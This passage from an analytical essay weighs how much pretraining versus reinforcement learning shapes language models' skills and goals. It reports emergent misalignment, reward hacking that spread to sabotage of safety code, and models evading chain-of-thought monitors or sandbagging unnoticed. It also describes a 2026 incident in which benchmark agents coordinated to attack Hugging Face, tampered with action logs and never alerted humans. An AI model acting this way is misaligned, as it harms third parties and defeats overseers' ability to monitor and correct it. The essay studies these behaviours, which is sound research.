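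Byrnes similarly answers that RL makes a small change that developers badly want, and that they would use imitation instead if they could, because it is cheaper. Developers often do this by distilling a stronger model, but a laboratory with the strongest model has no stronger one to distill.

The economic argument also assumes that laboratories know how much each stage will improve the model and can expand either one. Good text may run out before compute does, and writing a program to check a mathematical answer takes a person less work than writing out the solution. The share of compute a developer gives a stage is therefore reasonable evidence of what the developer expects to gain from using a little more compute there, but poor evidence of where the finished model's abilities came from, especially when the developer got its base model free.

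### RL's products in next-token training

Distillation makes it even harder to attribute gains to a stage, because one model can acquire another's RL gains by imitation. A company that fine-tunes its model on solutions from a competitor's RL-trained model has done only SFT. Byrnes would still count this as RL, since RL produced the behaviour that the second model copied, while someone who classifies training by its method would count it as imitation.

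The same thing can happen between generations of one company's models. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a kind of proof from 0.1 to 90 per cent, and the developer adds the successful proofs to the next model's mid-training data. The next model succeeds 50 per cent of the time before any RL and 95 per cent after it. A pass@k test would correctly show that this second round of RL only made an existing ability more reliable, but it would not show that the model had learned from examples produced by earlier RL.

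The agent sessions in the mid-training data of Singhal and colleagues may be a case of this, since an agent good enough to be worth recording has probably been through RL. To check whether the benefit of mid-training survived the start of RL, the team gave both fine-tuned models the same 20 steps of GRPO. The mid-trained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and kept its lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the pass@8 of the model without mid-training fell from 46.1 to 39.3 per cent, while the mid-trained model's stayed between 45 and 46. The fall is only six tasks in a single run, and Singhal and colleagues say that 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training increases what RL can add.

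Cursor combines imitation and RL in a single stage. When Composer 2.5 tries to use a tool that isn't available, the training software inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point in the record. The reminder changes the probabilities the model assigns to what it might write next. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities when the reminder is absent, as The Indian Express describes, while ordinary RL continues to reward the whole attempt. In effect, this is distillation in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the reminder. It also avoids the one-bit limit in Ord's calculation, because the target gives information about every token in the corrected passage.

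RL can also include functions of the harness. During the training of Composer 1.5, the software prompted the model for a summary whenever it ran out of context, and the model then continued from that summary. According to Cursor, the model learned to write useful summaries as part of RL. A harness could also have obtained summaries by prompting a model without this training, so assigning the ability wholly to the harness or to RL would be arbitrary.

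### RL before pretraining has finished

Researchers have also experimented with the usual order of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each unfinished copy further in different ways on problems modelled on GSM8K. Some copies went straight to GRPO with a reward based on the final answer. Others had SFT on one worked solution per problem, either alone or followed by RL on the same problems.

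RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, 8 per cent of the planned total, it raised the first-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL did about as well on the first attempt as SFT followed by RL, although it never used a worked solution.

The order also affected how the scores changed:

| Training step | First-attempt score | Score with 32 attempts |
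|---|---|---|
| RL directly on an unfinished base model | Rises | Rises |
| SFT on an unfinished base model | Rises | Rises |
| RL after SFT | Rises further | Falls slightly |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing other researchers attribute to RL comes largely from the SFT before it. They suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the training problems, so RL refines those solutions instead of finding new ones.

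However, a higher score with 32 attempts is weak evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of failing 32 times in a row. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts and found that RL narrowed coverage in base models with no SFT. The results may differ because the undisclosed synthetic mathematics in Qwen's pretraining has an effect like that of SFT, but the number of attempts could also explain the difference.

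The early results are somewhat selective too. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when the team changed only the random seed, and the published scores come from runs that worked. The unfinished models had also already trained on mathematics. It made up about 20 per cent of the corpus, so if it was evenly mixed, the model would have seen about 800 million tokens of it by the first successful RL run. The Olmo team originally assembled the source of this corpus for mid-training, which shows how loosely the stage names fit the data.

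On the harder problems of MATH, direct RL was less effective than SFT. A model with four billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, scored higher, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, and direct RL then matched SFT. Generating more attempts per problem during RL didn't change the final result. RL could therefore begin early, but its gains still depended on the pretraining data.

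SFT alone, using all of the roughly 23 worked solutions available per problem, beat both direct RL and SFT followed by RL with 8 or 32 attempts. But SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. That fits Ord's idea that RL teaches narrowly, at least in that RL on mathematics didn't improve the other scores.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues ran SFT and RL together instead of one after the other. At each step, they calculated an update from each and applied the average. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this one scored highest with 32 attempts, but it scored lower on the first attempt than either SFT or direct RL.

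Qu cites this work as evidence that the effects of RL can't be cleanly separated from its starting state. Qu also cites a finding that a checkpoint with a higher score after SFT can end up weaker than a lower-scoring one after identical RL. A developer who optimized each stage separately could therefore get a worse system.

### What AlphaZero learned from self-play

A more radical form of the objection is that the human text itself may be unnecessary. The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned to imitate human games of Go before it improved through RL. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and no human games. It learned in a loop:

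1. A network looks at a position and estimates how good each legal move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, which gives a better set of move probabilities.
3. The program chooses its moves from the search results and plays both sides until the game ends.
4. The network trains to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result.

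Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one position is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ the network's prediction of it, $\pi(a)$ the probability that the search gives to move $a$, and $p(a)$ the network's own probability for that move. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people commonly play and went on to beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

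The second part of the loss has the same form as the next-token prediction loss. It trains the network to imitate its own search instead of people. So even here, imitation and learning from reward work together, and the network learns from a detailed target at every move as well as from the eventual result.

Board games suit this method in several ways. The rules are exact, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and it can try a move in the search and take it back. Every finished game has a clear result, and even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, so the program can learn from the start. Playing against itself gives the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage, which keeps the outcome of each game hard to predict and therefore informative.

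### The case for learning from rewards first

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should be trained the same way. They think next-token prediction encourages a model to exploit superficial patterns in text, and that this confines later RL to a poor region of possible solutions. Human text also tends to record conclusions without the reasoning behind them, as a record of a Go game contains the moves but not the players' reasons.

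AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in several ways, so Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9×9 Go board. One agent learned from scratch through RL. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players, and some then had RL with a KL penalty for moving away from their imitation of those players:

| Opponent | Win rate of the agent trained from scratch |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
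| Imitation, then RL with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

The results show that a strong penalty for departing from human play limits what RL can find, as the reweighting formula would predict, but they don't show that imitation alone does. Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same play. They argue that removing the penalty from a language model usually leads to gibberish that earns reward. However, RLVR often works with a weak penalty or none.

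They couldn't train a language model from scratch by RL, so they ran a substitute experiment on a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. It scored 89 per cent on new questions before training, 93 after RL alone, and 80 after SFT followed by RL. The SFT examples contained only answers, so the model stopped writing out its working and RL had no working to improve. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers but weaker evidence about pretraining, since the most successful model had been pretrained too.

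The main obstacle to RL without pretraining is that a network with random weights, choosing from about 40,000 tokens at each step, would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Han and colleagues propose starting RL on artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, then gradually enlarging the vocabulary until the model can move on to language. They cite the widespread practice of training on code before natural language as evidence that skills from such tasks might transfer.

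Han and colleagues would also put knowledge in an external memory and have a separate reasoning network consult it a little at a time, because they think knowledge and reasoning are entangled in existing models. This split would be modular by design, but it differs from the one discussed earlier because RL would supply the reasoning skill and not just direct it. They tested models on an obscure programming language with eight commands. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 2 per cent of the time and OpenAI's RL-trained o1 did so 71 per cent of the time, but neither managed more than 1 per cent at sorting a list of five elements. Both models are now old, so their failures don't show what current models can do.

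Han and colleagues question their own design because it isn't clear that reasoning can be separated from memory. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people do. The researchers also concede that skills learned on artificial tasks may not transfer to language.

### Rewards for open-ended tasks

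David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, make a broader case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running out. They think future agents should instead learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or an exam result. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof shows how far experience can extend human data, but it still started from that data.

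Formal mathematics shares Go's most useful features, since a computer can check a proof exactly and with little computation. Most work has no such check. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, no simulator can replay that year a million times, and the result depends on much besides the plan. Developers can use a quicker measure instead, such as a user's rating or a test suite, but a model may learn to raise its score without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express reports Cursor's warning that training on synthetic tasks had made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking, even in programming, where checks are unusually good.

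Some developers have begun to train on experience from real use. Cursor says it turns users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals and releases improved versions several times a day. A company can easily collect this feedback from a product people already use, but nobody would use a network with random weights, so in this case learning from experience depends on a model that first learned from human text.

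Other researchers have moved RL into pretraining. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that let a model reason before it predicts the next token, or that score its reasoning about the next sentence against the training text. The training text replaces a human judge or a unit test, so RL can use text on any subject. But people wrote most of that text, and the model is rewarded for predicting it.

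## Where goals and dispositions come from

The modular split also implies that the predictor is passive and that the system's goals come from the later layer. This could be wrong even if pretraining supplied all the skill, because the predictor might have tendencies of its own.

A disposition here means a tendency to act in a certain way, such as admitting mistakes, across many situations. A system pursues a goal to the extent that it changes its actions to reach a particular result when something gets in the way. Both definitions concern behaviour, so they apply whether or not the system has a mind.

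### A predictor of many characters

To predict the next line of a quarrel, a network has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person is after. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, therefore describes a base model as a simulator, which can continue the words of a doctor, a swindler or a fictional robot without being any of them. One can write this as a mixture:

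$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a continuation, and $c$ is a kind of character who might be speaking. Each new sentence makes some characters more likely and others less.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, rather than building a personality from nothing. They leave open whether the network also has aims that belong to no character.

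In this account, as in the modular split, a later stage decides which goals the system pursues, but the candidates, with their motives and habits, come from pretraining. In an example from Byrnes, a base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. That is only a prediction, but if a harness lets the model's text control a heater, the same kind of prediction can turn the heating up. The goal-seeking comes from patterns in human text, and the harness only connects them to the world.

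Instructions in the harness can also change an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tests designed to induce mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made such mistakes in 18.8 per cent of cases, but in only 8.0 per cent when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For Astra, the figures were 3.4 and 3.0 per cent. The card labels the runs without the policy "base model", although both models had completed further training. Sol may have done better simply because the policy specified what the user wanted, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that its dispositions changed.

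### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

If a model contains many characters, a little training on one kind of bad act might bring out a character who behaves badly in other ways too. Betley, Tan and colleagues found something like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, which had already been through its usual post-training, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. When they then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised AI enslaving people or gave dangerous advice.

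| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| None | About 0% |
| Secure code | About 0% |
| Insecure code, with no reason given | About 20% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | About 0% |

The last two rows involve the same sort of code, so writing it wasn't enough by itself to change how the model behaved elsewhere. The mixture formula suggests why the reason for writing the code matters. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability of playing a malicious character and a 99 per cent probability of playing a careful one. The malicious character plants a security hole in 80 per cent of its programs, and the careful one leaves one by accident in 5 per cent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16, so its probability rises to 14 per cent after one example, 72 per cent after two and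 98 per cent after three. If the user wants insecure code for a class, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change.

Real fine-tuning is messier than this calculation. By the calculation, 6,000 examples would leave almost no trace of the careful character, yet after training on that many, GPT-4o still answered most questions normally, and its share of misaligned answers was lower on a wider set of questions. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, only about 5 per cent of answers were misaligned. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent in a newer OpenAI model. It also finds the effect in a base model, so the effect doesn't require the usual further training.

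Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appeared when they trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, which shows that a very small change can shift a model's conduct on many subjects.

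RL can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it became misaligned more broadly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Adjusting this feature could raise or lower the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behavior.

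The closest experiment to commercial practice is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The team gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then ran RL in environments from Anthropic's own training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of tests. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same in both cases, so the spread to other situations depended on what cheating implied about the character, as persona selection would predict.

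These experiments are evidence against the view that the pretrained model is a passive predictor. Nothing in the code examples mentioned world domination, so the fine-tuning must have drawn on associations the model already had. The experiments support the other half of the modular split better, since a brief later stage of training changed which tendencies governed the model's behaviour.

### How easily safety training comes off

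Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can accidentally weaken this training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5 to about 32 per cent. Llama 2's chat model also became less safe, but the change was smaller.

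This fits the wrapper described earlier, a thin learned layer over abilities that remain intact. But it differs from emergent misalignment. A model that has lost its refusals does more of what users ask, good or bad, whereas Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but produced hostile opinions that users hadn't asked for. Since a model's refusals and its general character can change separately, a single layer is unlikely to hold all of a system's goals.

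### Byrnes's dilution argument

Byrnes accepts that pretraining shapes goals, and fears that RL will gradually replace them. His argument has four steps:

1. Imitation produces a model whose outputs resemble those of people, including their faults.
2. RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, so abilities built by RL come with a ruthless pursuit of the score by any available means.
3. Current models owe most of their abilities to imitation and a smaller part to RL, so they are mostly human-like and occasionally ruthless.
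4. As developers add more RL, the human-like part becomes diluted.

His example of the first step is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL training. It was badly misaligned, but he thinks its outbursts were humanlike, unlike the single-minded goal-seeking of some recent agents. He doesn't count RLHF as part of the second step because he thinks it makes models more agreeable without giving them new abilities.

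The second step needs a qualification, which the reweighting formula makes clear. If an honest solution and a cheat earn the same reward, the formula keeps their relative frequency the same. Take an invented model that solves a task honestly in 10 per cent of attempts and fools the checker in 1 per cent, and compare it with the same model on a task that nobody can do honestly. With $\beta$ at about 0.11, as in the earlier example, RL has these effects:

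| Task | Before RL: honest, cheat, fail | After RL: honest, cheat, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 10%, 1%, 89% | 91%, 9%, under 1% |
| Impossible | 0%, 1%, 99% | 0%, 99%, 1% |

Honest work remains ten times as common as cheating on the solvable task, but on the impossible task RL can reward only cheating. A developer could reduce cheating's share on both tasks by penalising it when the checker detects it. So how ruthless RL makes a model depends on the tasks and the scoring as well as the amount of RL. The Anthropic experiment suggests that a real network may also carry a habit it learned on impossible tasks over to ordinary ones.

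In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one critic objected that goals and ways of reasoning may take very little information to specify, since a complete RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. Almost all the information in a model could be facts about pastry shops and capital cities that don't affect how it behaves. RL's small share of the information, or of Byrnes's bits of selection, would then be almost no evidence of its share of the goals. The rank-1 adapters support this objection, because a tiny update changed behavior broadly.

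Byrnes largely agreed, but said pretraining is still relevant to goals, as the example of the coat shows. He also couldn't say from first principles how fast RL dilutes the effects of imitation. The same critic thought the outcome might be a ruthless agent with some leftover human habits, or an enthusiastic, human-like one with ruthless instincts it would disown on reflection. The corpus also contains the writings of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens. If RL combined and exaggerated pieces of these, their human origin would offer little reassurance.

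### Readable reasoning as evidence

Byrnes also uses the readability of chains of thought to estimate how far RL has changed a model. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning. RL usually scores only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable, and he would expect it to drift towards a string of unrelated tokens. Chains of thought in current models are sometimes odd but still mostly intelligible, so he infers that RL has had much less influence than imitation.

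The inference assumes that strong RL would push a model away from ordinary language. But GRPO reinforces every token of a successful answer, including the plain English, so a model that starts out reasoning in English may continue to do so even as its decisions change a great deal. Another critic argued that human language may also be an efficient tool for reasoning about many subjects. Developers sometimes shape the wording directly, as the Mellum 2 team did when it reduced the reward for answers full of second thoughts.

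A model's reasoning can also stay readable while the computation that produces it changes. A chain of thought may leave out steps, use familiar words in new senses, or give reasons that had no effect on the answer. Similarly, a mathematician's notes use ordinary language and symbols but leave out much of the insight behind them. Byrnes replied that he claims only that RL can't have totally transformed a model whose reasoning we can still follow. He compares a teenager in her first number theory class with the expert she becomes years later, whose notes her younger self couldn't have understood. He is probably right about this, but RL could still greatly change what a model tries to achieve.

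GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that a model's reasoning can become less informative without turning into gibberish. OpenAI measures monitorability, roughly how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect misconduct. According to system card passages that The Stack quotes, Astra's monitorability was substantially lower than that of previous models, and lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

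These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, Astra could perform badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper describing chains of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

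Byrnes's test measures only how far the text is from random tokens, so it could give much the same result for Astra and Sol. Yet the text of Astra's reasoning was less useful than Sol's for monitoring the model's conduct. This decline could be due to more RL or to greater ability, whatever its source, so it doesn't show that RL now has more influence than imitation. It does weaken the case for using the readability of a model's reasoning to measure the influence of either.

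### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 seems at first to be a clear case of the score-seeking Byrnes describes. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. Agents that should have been isolated began exchanging messages on an improvised board, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder initially reported OpenAI's account that they did so to steal the benchmark's solutions.

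OpenAI then let outside researchers examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. For 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI analyst tagged every reason it found in their reasoning:

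| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

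The agents cared about the scorer because many had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents worked out early how to produce the right flags, but they had read the paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags, but they spent days on a plan to pass it.

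Their conduct fits Byrnes's second step in several ways. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human, and none did.

But a pure score-seeker wouldn't give up its own score, and some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the other agents. Many thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, but at least one had a large part of its budget left and hesitated before agreeing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents free-riding on the work of others. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering,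 even though the agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack.

This loyalty could come from human stories about teams or from further training. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents also tried to alter the record of their actions but assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they may have learned this assumption during RL, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, or picked it up from the benchmark's paper or general knowledge.

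The incident proves that these models could cross a boundary they recognised in pursuit of a better score, but it can't show which stage of training gave them that disposition. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The 1,200 agents also weren't independent cases. Nearly all were copies of two models, and they read and answered one another's messages. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The agents came from a pool of tens of thousands, in which those with impossible tasks were more likely to look for another way and find the board.

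Running the same tasks on the pre-RL model would be more informative, but that model might lack the skill to work for days or break into anything. If it didn't attack, researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked the goal or only the ability. A fairer comparison would give both versions easy opportunities to cheat and count how often each took them.

OpenAI made a related comparison of two finished models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. After the incident, it selected very hard ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where an agent should have known not to look. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attempt on the forbidden flag in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target this test, though Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. In another test,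 which OpenAI built after Astra's training ended, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

OpenAI cautions that a model that passes one test may still be unreliable elsewhere, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Still, a newer and more capable model did better on these tests, which is evidence against the idea that each generation must become more ruthless. We can't tell from the results which stage of training caused the improvement, because OpenAI made changes throughout, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in RL.
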